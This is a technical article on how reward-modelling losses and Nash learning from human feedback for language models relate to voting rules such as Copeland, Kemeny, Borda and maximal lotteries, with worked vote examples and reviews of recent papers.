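| Option | Majorities won | Net vote margin | Copeland place | Kemeny place | Borda place |
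|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | -12 | First | Last | Fourth |
| B, C and D (each) | 2 | +16 | Tied second | Top three | Tied first |
| E | 1 | -36 | Last | Fourth | Last |

The Copeland rule puts A first because A wins three of its four comparisons. The Kemeny rule puts A last because those wins are narrow and A loses to E by a wide margin. Every ranking contradicts at least the minority votes on each pair, 458 in total, and overruling a majority adds that majority's vote margin. The order B, C, D, E, A overrules A's three wins and D's win over B, each with a margin of 2, for a total of 466. Any ranking with A first must overrule E's win over A, which adds 18, and at least one majority in the cycle among B, C and D, so it contradicts at least 478 votes. Three rankings tie at 466, one for each way of breaking that cycle, and all three put A last.

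These totals describe possible voters only if some set of 100 complete rankings produces them. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) recalls Debord's proof that, given enough voters, some set of complete rankings produces any set of even vote margins. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) also sets out the construction, which uses pairs of voters who agree on only one comparison. To give A a margin of 2 over B, one voter ranks A, B, C, D, E and another ranks E, D, C, A, B. The six margins of 2 need one such pair each and the four margins of 18 need nine each, for a total of 42 pairs, or 84 voters. Eight pairs with exactly opposite rankings bring the electorate to 100 without changing any margin.

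Minimising Soft Copeland on these votes never puts A, the Copeland winner, first. With λτ² at 0.1, the minimising rewards, in units of τ, are 0 for B, C and D, -0.47 for A and -0.62 for E, so A is fourth, as under Borda. Lowering λτ² to 0.01 sharpens the loss, which is supposed to bring it closer to Copeland, but A falls to -2.35 and E to -1.41, so A is last, as under Kemeny. A and E swap places when λτ² is about 0.064.

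E also determines whether A comes first, even though E does not win. Without E on the ballot, A beats each of the other three options, and all three rules rank it first. An and colleagues argue from their second theorem that Soft Copeland, like Copeland, violates the condition that the order of two options should depend only on how voters order those two. The theorem can't support that inference, but the conclusion is correct. At low temperatures, adding E moves A from above B to below it, even though no voter has changed how they order A and B.

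### What the experiments can detect

An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over 5, 7 or 9 options, with one free reward per option. For the first experiment, they built four kinds of population. Two had options of different underlying quality, with sharper differences in one than in the other. The third had near-ties, and the fourth had majority cycles. They sampled comparisons from each population and trained with all three losses at a range of settings. They then recorded whether the top-ranked option was the Copeland winner and how many pairs the fitted ranking ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking.

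Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but its results were sensitive to its settings in nearly tied cases. The logistic loss missed the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tie populations. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did.

Finding the Copeland winner is weak evidence that a loss implements the Copeland rule. Copeland and Kemeny both rank a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and a population with options of different quality normally has one. Only the cyclic population could separate the two rules, and some cycles can't. If five options stand in a circle and each beats the next two, all five have two wins, so whichever is ranked first is a Copeland winner. The 100 votes above would have been a decisive test of which rule the loss follows.

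The sensitivity to near-ties is expected from the penalty, since small vote margins push the loss towards Borda. The logistic loss result is harder to explain. An and colleagues report that its ranking was far from the Kemeny ranking in all four populations, including those with clear differences in quality. If a better option is more likely to win against every rival, and all pairs are compared equally often, then the quality, Borda and Kemeny rankings are the same. With enough data, the logistic loss should have found that ranking. Any large distance from the Kemeny ranking in those populations would have to come from something other than the voting rule, such as too few comparisons or training that stopped early.

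In the second experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden contexts with different preferences, and An and colleagues varied how common each context was. The logistic loss often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first. Soft Copeland usually succeeded when that winner was stable, and Soft Kemeny always did. Since the two differ only in their temperature and the penalty, a gap between their results comes from those settings rather than from a difference between Copeland and Kemeny.

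The third experiment measured the size of each loss's slope at different reward gaps after training. An and colleagues describe the logistic loss's slope as concentrated near a gap of zero and decaying quickly on either side. This doesn't match the loss's formula for a single vote, in which the slope fades only when the rewards agree with the vote. The slopes of the sigmoid and tanh losses do concentrate near zero.

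How much it matters in practice to confuse the two rules depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. Ding and colleagues counted such cases in several collections of ranked ballots. They found one among 364 political elections, which averaged about 45,000 voters, and 6,050 (27 per cent) among 22,477 polls from the online voting service CIVS, which averaged 27 voters and ten options. Ties probably account for some of the CIVS cases, as they are common in small groups. A developer who collects a few dozen judgements on each prompt has about as many voters as a CIVS poll, so Copeland and Kemeny could pick different responses fairly often.

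An and colleagues acknowledge that they study the minimum of each loss under unlimited data, not the effects of finite samples, an imperfect reward model or training a chatbot on the result. They leave large annotation datasets to future work. The paper appeared in January 2026, and no corrected version or published reply seems to have followed. An and Du repeated the Copeland claim in their review a month later. They also warned that a neural network trained to imitate a voting rule may match the rule's outcomes on typical data without satisfying its axioms, and this applies equally to Soft Copeland.

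The review also suggests using a weighted sum of losses as a compromise between voting rules. Combining Soft Copeland with Soft Kemeny would mostly mix two temperatures of one loss. Combining the logistic loss with the sigmoid loss is more interesting, because it mixes Borda with Kemeny. At the same temperature, the sum is convex as long as the sigmoid loss has no more weight than the logistic loss. But on the five votes at a temperature of 1, C comes first only if the sigmoid loss has at least about 3.8 times the weight of the logistic loss, and the sum is then no longer convex.

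### Pareto optimality in the axiom table

In their table of axioms, An and colleagues list the logistic loss as Pareto optimal. This is correct when rewards are unrestricted and every pair is compared equally often, but Ge and colleagues proved that with linear rewards the loss can violate Pareto optimality by reversing a unanimous preference. The experiments could not have revealed this problem, because every option had its own free reward.

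Soft Copeland has the same limitation. With unrestricted rewards and equally many comparisons per pair, it satisfies Pareto optimality at any setting. The earlier exchange argument still works because swapping two rewards leaves the set of reward gaps, and so the total penalty, unchanged. With linear rewards, the argument fails again. If the scale of the weights is fixed and the penalty is negligible, the sharp limit is the Kemeny rule restricted to rankings that a linear reward can express. Ge and colleagues show how this rule can go wrong.

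Their example has 20 options, seven features and six voters. A linear reward gives the features weights w1 to w7. For two of the options, the first ranks above the second exactly when w1 > w2. The other 18 options form six groups of three. The order within the first group depends on whether w2 > w3, within the second on whether w3 > w4, and so on to the sixth, which depends on whether w7 > w1. In each group of three, the middle option lies halfway between the other two, so the whole group reverses at once. No weights can satisfy w1 > w2 > ... > w7 > w1, so every linear reward has to reverse the two-option group or at least one group of three.

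All six voters agree on the order of the first two options, and each voter reverses a different group of three. A ranking that reverses the first two options contradicts six votes on that pair. It also contradicts one voter on three pairs in each of the six groups, which adds 18 votes for a total of 24. A ranking that reverses a group of three instead contradicts five voters on that group's three pairs, or 15 votes. It also contradicts one voter on three pairs in each of the other five groups, which adds another 15 for a total of 30. The restricted Kemeny rule therefore reverses the one preference on which all the voters agree, because that preference involves only one pair.

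## Training a convex loss on majority labels

To follow the Copeland rule, a developer has to find the majority on each pair before training. This means collecting several annotators' choices for each pair and keeping one majority label, the choice that most of them made. Training then minimises the ordinary logistic loss on these labels,

M(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which a majority prefers a to b. Ge and colleagues studied this kind of loss for linear rewards. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, study it for unrestricted rewards and call the method Copeland RLHF.

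### Counting majorities instead of votes

With unrestricted rewards, the proof that the logistic loss gives the Borda ranking needs only one change. Each pair now has one label instead of n votes, so setting the slope in r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) - r(b)) = number of majorities that a wins,

where the sum runs over every option b other than a. As before, an option with a larger number on the right must have a higher reward. That number is now the Copeland score, so a convex loss produces the Copeland ranking.

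For the 100 voters from the previous section, the logistic loss on majority labels ranks A first with a reward of 0.91, while B, C and D get 0 and E gets -0.91. Soft Copeland never puts A first for these voters, although A wins three of its four comparisons.

The fitted rewards depend on the labels only through the number of majorities each option wins. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recall a result that helps to explain this. Among all sets of pairwise probabilities with the same win totals, the Bradley-Terry model has the highest entropy. It leaves the outcome of each pair as uncertain as those totals allow, so the fit does not depend on which rivals an option beat.

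Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. In the earlier cyclic example, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so training on majority labels gives all three the same reward. Training on the individual votes with the logistic loss ranks them C, B, A.

The proof requires every pair to have a total weight of one label. An even number of annotators can split equally, so Xiao and colleagues assume an odd number or break ties arbitrarily. Dropping the tied pairs would leave some options with fewer comparisons than others, and the proof would no longer apply. Adding half a label in each direction keeps the weights equal and counts a tie as half a win for each option.

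### A proof that needs a penalty

Xiao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that, if every voter ranks all the responses, this loss satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. Majority consistency requires the output to rank an option first if more than half the voters do. They first show that the loss implements the Copeland rule, then that this rule satisfies the four axioms.

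The first step has a gap because it assumes that the slope reaches zero at finite rewards. A Condorcet winner among k options wins k - 1 majorities, but the left side of the equation is a sum of k - 1 sigmoids, each less than 1, so no finite rewards can make the two sides equal. The proof therefore fails in every case where pairwise majority consistency or Condorcet consistency imposes a requirement.

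Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards guarantees a finite minimum. The penalty adds λr(a) to the left side, which still rises with r(a), so the Copeland ranking follows for every positive λ. On the five votes (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B), the majority labels are C over A, C over B and A over B, and the fitted rewards are equally spaced in the order C, A, B.

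| Penalty strength λ | Reward gap between neighbours |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 |

With majority labels and equal weights on every pair, weakening the penalty widens the gaps without limit but never changes the order. With the sigmoid loss, a strong enough penalty turns the Kemeny ranking into the Borda ranking. Unequal weights can change the order under majority labels too. If λ is 1 and the label for A over B counts nine times as much as the other two, A moves above C.

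The proof of Pareto optimality also needs a small addition. If every voter prefers a to b, then a beats every option that b beats, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that b never ranks above a, which still allows a tie. But a also beats b, so a wins at least one more majority than b and receives a strictly higher reward.

### From a step in the rewards to a step in the votes

The loss on majority labels is convex, so gradient descent can minimise it without getting stuck in a local minimum. It does not jump when two rewards cross, as the Kemeny count does. The jump occurs earlier, when the developer turns votes into labels, because a label flips when support for the preferred option falls below 50 per cent.

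In the electorate of 100, A beats B by 51 to 49. If two of the voters who rank A directly above B swap them, B wins by 51 to 49. B then has three wins and A has two, so the same training run gives B a reward of 0.91 and A a reward of 0, the reverse of their original rewards. Measured on the individual votes, the swap would reduce A's average win rate by half a percentage point.

If people's opinions vary gradually across similar prompts, the majority label flips abruptly where opinion is evenly divided. A reward model has to learn from these flips, and a neural network can only approximate them.

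Majority labels can also make the rewards diverge, because they remove the minority's votes and therefore the disagreement that, according to Hollender and Kraiczy, limits reward gaps. For a 51-49 pair on its own, the logistic loss on individual votes is lowest at a gap of 0.04, but the loss on the majority label keeps falling as the gap grows.

### Is one label per pair already a majority label?

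Xiao and colleagues argue that common practice already matches their method. They reason that developers usually pay one person to judge each pair, since a second judgement would double the cost. That person's choice is then the majority label, so standard training is the same as training on majority labels. Under this assumption, reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency (their Theorem 3.3). They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the theorems against it.

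In this theorem, however, the "majority" label on each pair comes from a single person. Suppose a developer labels the three pairs in the five-vote example by asking one randomly chosen voter about each. The label for A versus B always favours A, while each label involving C favours C with probability 0.6.

| Labels drawn | Probability | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A, C over B | 36% | C, A, B |
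| A over C, C over B | 24% | A, C, B |
| A over C, B over C | 16% | A, B, C |
| C over A, B over C | 24% | all three tied |

The fitted ranking agrees with the recorded labels whenever they are consistent, as the theorem requires. But it matches the majority ranking of the five voters only 36 per cent of the time, and it puts A first more often than C.

Labelling in practice can differ from this, which weakens the argument further. Xiao and colleagues quote a 2022 OpenAI paper in which each labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. They say they know of no requirement for a labeller to give a strict ranking, and their assumption allows one person's choices to form a cycle. But someone who ranks the responses cannot produce a cycle, and the reward model then learns that person's ranking for the prompt. In the five-vote example, that ranking would be C, A, B with probability 0.6 and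 A, B, C with probability 0.4.

A reward model also has to fit many prompts with the same parameters, so it doesn't learn each labeller's choices separately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes how, when a model's representation cannot distinguish some responses, the logistic loss fits the average preference over all the pairs that share a representation. If different people label many such pairs once each, this has the same effect as collecting many votes on one pair. The model fits the share of votes on each side, which again produces the Borda ranking.

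The equivalence therefore holds for a fixed set of labels with unrestricted rewards, but it does not show that standard training respects the majority of a wider population. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labelling. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgements per pair, and mention that some studies assume developers already combine labels this way.

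### The number of labels as a smoothing parameter

A developer who cannot ask everyone can ask k randomly chosen people about each pair, with k odd, and keep the majority's choice. If a share p of the population prefers a to b, the label favours a with probability

q(p) = Σ C(k,j) · p^j · (1 - p)^(k-j),

where j runs from (k + 1)/2 to k and C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j people from k. The expected loss is the logistic loss with q(p) in place of p, so minimising it ranks options by their total probability of winning a label. When k is 1, q(p) equals p and the result is the Borda ranking. As k grows, q(p) approaches a step at 50 per cent and the result approaches the Copeland ranking.

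For a large population with the same proportions as the five votes, the totals change as follows.

| Labels per pair | Chance that the label for A and C favours C | Total win rate of A | Total win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.400 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 1.352 | 1.296 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 1.317 | 1.365 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 1.154 | 1.692 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 | 2 |

C ranks above A once the chance in the second column exceeds two thirds, which happens between three and five labels per pair. So a developer who takes the majority of three labels per pair still gets A first in expectation, although C is the Condorcet winner.

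The number of labels, k, controls how steep the step in the vote share is, much as the temperature in the sigmoid loss controls how steep the step in the reward gap is. Near an even split, the slope of q(p) is 1 for one label, 1.5 for three and about 8 for 101. The slope grows roughly with the square root of k, so doubling it takes about four times as many labels. Lowering the temperature makes the sigmoid loss harder to optimise, whereas raising k requires more labelling but keeps the loss on majority labels convex.

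The number of labels needed depends mainly on how close the majorities are. To establish the majority on a pair, a developer might require a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes a tie. This takes about 120 labels when the split is 59-41 and about 9,600 when it is 51-49. The electorate of 100 has four pairs split 59-41 and six split 51-49, so a developer sampling from a large population with the same proportions would need about 58,000 labels for five responses to one prompt. Establishing that B has a higher total win rate than A takes only about 5,000 labels, 500 on each of the ten pairs.

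With fewer labels, the majority label for a close pair is nearly random. When the electorate is split 51-49 on a pair, five labels identify the majority 52 per cent of the time, and 101 labels do so 58 per cent of the time. In this electorate, minimising the expected loss ranks A fourth, as Borda does, until there are about 1,100 labels per pair, after which it ranks A first. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more labellers and much more data.

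Taking the majority label can be worthwhile when each pair has a correct answer. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), a study of image classification with several noisy labels per item, treats disagreement as error and reports that majority voting greatly reduces the error rate when individual labels are fairly accurate. Majority voting helps little on a divided question. If the option that 60 per cent of annotators choose counts as correct, one label is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the majority of five is still wrong 32 per cent of the time.

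Majority labels also make a reward model overstate how much people agree. For an isolated pair with a 60-40 split, the best reward gap is 0.41 with individual labels and 1.70 with majority labels from 25 people. The second gap implies that 85 per cent of people prefer the more popular response. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts this kind of distortion for classifiers in general, and predicts that it worsens with more labels per item. The paper also predicts that training on the separate labels will give fewer classification errors, provided that the model represents their uncertainty accurately. That condition may fail when people have conflicting values, because the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit every pattern of vote shares.

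### What majority labels guarantee for linear rewards

Linear rewards cannot always express the Copeland ranking, so the argument from the number of majority wins no longer applies. Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.6 shows that training on majority labels still guarantees pairwise majority consistency. The theorem requires that the loss on one label never rises as the reward gap grows in the label's favour and that it is lower at some gap than at a tie, but it does not require the loss to be convex.

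The proof assumes that some weights produce the majority ranking. Multiplying these weights by a large number widens every gap in the right direction, so the total loss approaches its lowest possible value, which is zero for the logistic loss. Any other ranking has at least one labelled pair tied or in the wrong order, and that pair alone adds at least 0.693 to the logistic loss. Weights with a total loss below 0.693 must therefore produce the majority ranking. The same argument covers unrestricted rewards, because a developer can give each option its own feature.

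This guarantee depends on the weights being free to grow. Hollender and Kraiczy's example has a single voter, so the individual votes are also the majority labels. Training with weights of length 1 reversed the voter's preference for c over b. With the same options, training ranks that pair correctly only if the permitted length exceeds about 4.3. A penalty that keeps the weights short can thus break pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards, even though the squared penalty above never changes the order of unrestricted rewards.

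The hinge loss can keep the weights finite. If linear rewards can express the majority ranking, some finite weights make every gap large enough to bring the total hinge loss to zero, and all such weights produce the majority ranking. The loss is also convex and has a usable gradient until all the pairs are far enough apart. It is less useful when majorities form a cycle. If three options beat one another in a circle, many rankings have the same lowest hinge loss, whereas the logistic loss makes the three rewards equal.

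Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.7 shows that no rule can guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. This result applies to every loss trained on majority labels, provided the developer breaks ties between optimal rankings consistently.

The proof uses nine options with four features. Eight of them each have a value of 1 or -1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, M, has a value of 1/5 on all four. M's reward is one fifth of the sum of the weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight options has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, so no linear reward can put M first unless all the weights are zero and every option ties.

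Each of five voters ranks one of the four positive options first and M second, so all five rank the four negative options below M. No positive option is first for more than two voters, so M beats every other option by a majority. For each positive option, Ge and colleagues give a set of five rankings in which no voter puts that option first, so all five prefer M to it. The rankings differ between sets, but the majority preference on each of the 36 pairs is the same.

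A rule that uses only the majority labels must return the same ranking for all these sets of votes. That ranking puts some option above M, and in at least one of the sets every voter prefers M to that option, so the rule reverses a unanimous preference. Majority labels do not distinguish 5-0 from 3-2, so they do not identify which option the rule can safely place above M.

The example has no majority ranking, because the majorities among the four positive options form a cycle. Ge and colleagues incorrectly describe it as having one that no linear reward can express. Their proof requires only that M is a Condorcet winner that no linear reward can rank first. With unrestricted rewards, M could come first, and the Copeland ranking would respect every unanimous preference. With linear rewards, a rule needs information about which preferences are unanimous as well as which have a majority, and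 Ge and colleagues' rule uses both.

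## Choosing a probability distribution instead of a ranking

When majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them. But a chatbot samples its responses at random, so developers can turn people's preferences directly into a probability for each response instead of ranking the responses.

### Lotteries that no other lottery beats

A lottery gives each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw an option from each and take the vote margin between them, m(a,b). If this margin is positive on average, p beats q. A maximal lottery is a lottery p that no other lottery beats, so that

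Σ p(a) · q(b) · m(a,b) ≥ 0

for every lottery q, where the sum runs over all options a and b. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with its systematic development.

On the five votes (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B), the maximal lottery gives C a probability of one. C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, so any lottery that sometimes picks A or B loses to C on average. The same argument applies to any Condorcet winner.

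Maximal lotteries are also Pareto optimal in the sense that they never pick an option that every voter ranks below some other option. A maximal lottery ties with itself and no option beats it, so every option it might pick must tie with it. Suppose it might pick b even though every voter prefers a to b. Then a does at least as well as b against every option, and better against b. Since b ties with the lottery, a would beat the lottery, which is impossible.

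When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery chooses randomly among several options. In the earlier cyclic example, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1. The maximal lottery picks B with probability 60 per cent, and A and C with probability 20 per cent each. Against A, for example, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing by one vote and a 20 per cent chance of winning by three, so its average margin is zero. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the vote margin between the other two. C's large victory over A therefore gives B the highest probability, whereas the logistic loss ranks C first.

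For the electorate of 100 voters on which Copeland, Kemeny and Borda disagree, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of about 47 per cent, B, C and D about 16 per cent each, and E 5 per cent. A is the most likely option, although the Kemeny rule ranks it last. E gets some probability because it is the only option that beats A.

Linear programming can find a maximal lottery in time polynomial in the number of options, even when majorities form cycles. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. The adapted conditions still allow a third option to affect the probabilities of the other two. If A is removed from the cyclic example, B takes all the probability because it beats C. C's probability falls from 20 per cent to zero, although no voter has changed how they order B and C.

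### A game between two policies

A policy is the probability distribution from which a chatbot draws its response to a prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training a policy by setting it against another one. Write P(a ≻ b) for the share of people who prefer a to b, counting it as 1/2 when a and b are the same response. The win rate of policy π against policy π' is

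P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(a) · π'(b) · P(a ≻ b).

One player chooses π to raise this number and the other chooses π' to lower it, so the game is zero-sum, apart from a constant. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. A win rate is 1/2 plus half the average vote margin, measured as a share of voters, so the equilibrium policies for a single prompt are exactly the maximal lotteries.

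Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence and extend it to people who are indifferent between two responses, provided they choose each with equal probability. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same solution under the name "minimax winner" and tests it on simulated control tasks.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P(a ≻ b). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the estimate for each pair does not depend on how often developers sample other pairs, whereas the ranking from the logistic loss can change with those frequencies.

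### Why smooth payoffs do not guarantee convergence

The game's payoff has none of the steps that make the Kemeny count hard to optimise. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff is linear in π's probabilities, and its slope in π(a) is a's win rate against that opponent. Optimisation is still difficult because the opponent also learns.

Suppose a policy trains against itself on the cyclic votes. Each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η × its current win rate), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the probabilities start equal, C has the highest win rate, so its probability rises first. B's probability rises next because B beats C, then A's because A beats B, and then C's again, so the policy circles the equilibrium instead of approaching it.

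We can measure its distance from the equilibrium p with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, π) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/π(a)),

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In this example, each step increases the divergence unless the policy is already at the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not reverse it.

The average of all the policies produced during training can still converge if the step sizes are suitable. But using that average means storing many versions of a language model or training another model to imitate them. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues note that some variants of the method achieve this, including optimistic ones, which adjust each step using a prediction of the next gradient.

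### What the reference penalty changes

Another way to stop the circling is to penalise each player for departing from a reference policy μ, usually the language model before preference training. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') - λ · KL(π, μ) + λ · KL(π', μ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. To find it, fix the opponent and write P(y ≻ π') for the win rate of response y against it. At the best reply, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the payoff, so P(y ≻ π') - λ · log(π(y)/μ(y)) must be the same for every y. Both players use the same policy at the equilibrium, which therefore satisfies

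π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/λ).

If the penalty is very strong, π stays close to μ. When μ gives A, B and C equal probability, the average win rates from the five votes are 0.633 for A, 0.567 for C and 0.300 for B, so A comes first, as in the Borda ranking. The table shows how the equilibrium changes as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty strength λ | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
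| 0.5 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.02 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

A's win rate minus C's equals 0.5 · π(B) - 0.1, so A leads only while B has a probability above 20 per cent. A's easy wins over B count for less as the policy produces B less often. A and C are equally likely, at 40 per cent each, when λ is about 0.43.

An unequal reference can delay the change much further. If μ assigns 98 per cent to A and 1 per cent to each of the other two options, C overtakes A only when λ falls below about 0.022. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the penalised game can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/λ), which is about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. The reference probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by more than that, so a Condorcet winner that the original language model almost never produces may remain rare.

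Any positive penalty breaks Condorcet consistency in the strict sense, because every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. If everyone prefers a to b, training still raises a's probability relative to b's, because a has the higher win rate against any policy that can produce either of them. With a uniform reference, this makes a more likely than b at every penalty strength, but b can remain more likely if the reference favoured it strongly enough.

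The penalty also makes the equilibrium change gradually as the votes change. Without it, the maximal lottery for the five votes moves all its probability from C to A when support for C over A falls from just above to just below 50 per cent.

### From one step to the equilibrium

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) study a procedure that starts from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best reply to it, after accounting for the penalty. The first step gives the same policy as RLHF when each response's reward is its average win rate against the reference policy. Only later steps depend on which responses the new policy produces.

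On the five votes, with λ at 0.2 and a uniform reference, the first step gives A 52 per cent, C 38 per cent and B 10 per cent, so a developer who stops there gets the Borda winner, A. The second step gives C 52 per cent, A 40 per cent and B 8 per cent, which is already close to the equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang prove that two steps capture most of the effect when a single reward nearly explains the preferences, and they suggest that developers who find each round of training expensive might stop after two.

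Repeated best replies do not always settle down. On the cyclic votes with a uniform reference, they keep oscillating if λ is below about 0.085. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by taking smaller steps against a less changeable opponent. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with probabilities proportional to

π(y)^(1-ηλ) · μ(y)^(ηλ),

where η is again the step size. Each step starts from this mixture and multiplies every response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the mixture). If the step size shrinks at a set rate, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)).

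This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps when λ is 0.1 and about 8 million when λ is 0.01. These are upper limits, so training may converge much sooner, but the guarantee weakens as the penalty becomes small enough to respect majorities. The bound also assumes that the algorithm knows every win rate exactly and can adjust each response's probability separately. The payoff is linear in those probabilities but not in a neural network's weights.

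Sampling the comparisons makes convergence slower. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) considers players who learn only from the outcomes of sampled rounds in a game without a penalty. If they don't see their opponent's choices, the best possible high-probability error of the final policy shrinks in proportion to t^(-1/4) after t rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Seeing those choices improves the rate to t^(-1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

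Preference learning falls under the easier case, because developers can record both responses in a comparison. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) makes this point and proves a convergence rate that is also optimal in the number of available actions, up to logarithmic factors. For a language model, each possible response is an action, and there are so many that even this optimal rate is of little practical use without some way to generalise between responses.

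### Which guarantees survive

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of options whose members each beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. A method is Smith consistent if it gives probability only to options in this set. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that NLHF without a penalty is Smith consistent if no two responses are tied. Under the same assumption, this form of NLHF gives probability to more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

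They also argue that mixing will be common. In their model, each of m annotators independently draws a ranking of n responses, and no response is more popular than another by more than a fixed factor. With three annotators, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Because of the limit on popularity, this result is more relevant to a large set of plausible responses than to all the strings a language model could produce, most of which are nonsense that nearly everyone would rank last.

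Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* how much error in the preference model these guarantees can tolerate. They replace the payoff P(a ≻ b) with Ψ(P(a ≻ b)) for some function Ψ. Again assuming no ties, the equilibrium is Condorcet consistent exactly when Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. The equilibrium therefore remains Condorcet consistent even if the preference model misjudges the size of every majority, as long as it identifies the winning side.

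Smith consistency also requires that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 - t) = 2Ψ(1/2) if Ψ is continuous at 1/2. In practice, the model's estimates for a over b and for b over a must add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. A developer can enforce it by querying the model in both orders and averaging, which doubles the number of queries.

Neither property makes the policy reflect how many people hold each view. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response. Shi and colleagues consider a different goal, preference matching, under which the Bradley-Terry model would give the two responses probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent. They prove that no smooth Ψ can achieve this for every set of responses. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can achieve it, but for a language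 model that number is very large and usually unknown.

Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee about average benefit, assuming that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own rewards, scaled to a common range. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Let η now measure how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. For large η, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per person can do better. The distortion of RLHF without a penalty is at least about η. The guarantee for NLHF also holds with a reference penalty, if NLHF is compared with policies that stay equally close to the reference.

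### Experiments with language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the five votes on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted it to pick a favourite colour from three options and trained it on 2,048 comparisons drawn from the simulated voters. RLHF gave nearly all the probability to A, while a self-play method meant to produce the maximal lottery gave nearly all of it to C. When they removed B from the options, both methods chose C.

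They also simulated three voters whose preferences formed a symmetric cycle. Self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF converged to a single colour. All three colours have the same average win rate in this example, so chance differences in the data or training must have determined which colour RLHF produced. These results match the theory, but the only possible responses were three single words, so the experiment didn't test generalisation to unseen responses.

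Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF model in 59.8 per cent of comparisons and also beat each of the other 12 models. Performance depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A model trained only against itself won 48.9 per cent of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and one trained only against the reference policy won 14.8 per cent. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show NLHF to be superior, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. The experiment also did not test whether the policies respected majorities among people who disagree.

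### Objections to preference games

Randomised answers can be hard to justify to the people who receive them. In the cyclic example, one user in five would get A, although four of the five voters prefer C to A. Two people who ask the same question may get conflicting advice purely by chance. Language models already vary their answers, but a developer who wants a consistent policy on a contested question would have to choose one response from the lottery, and would again have to decide how to break the cycle.

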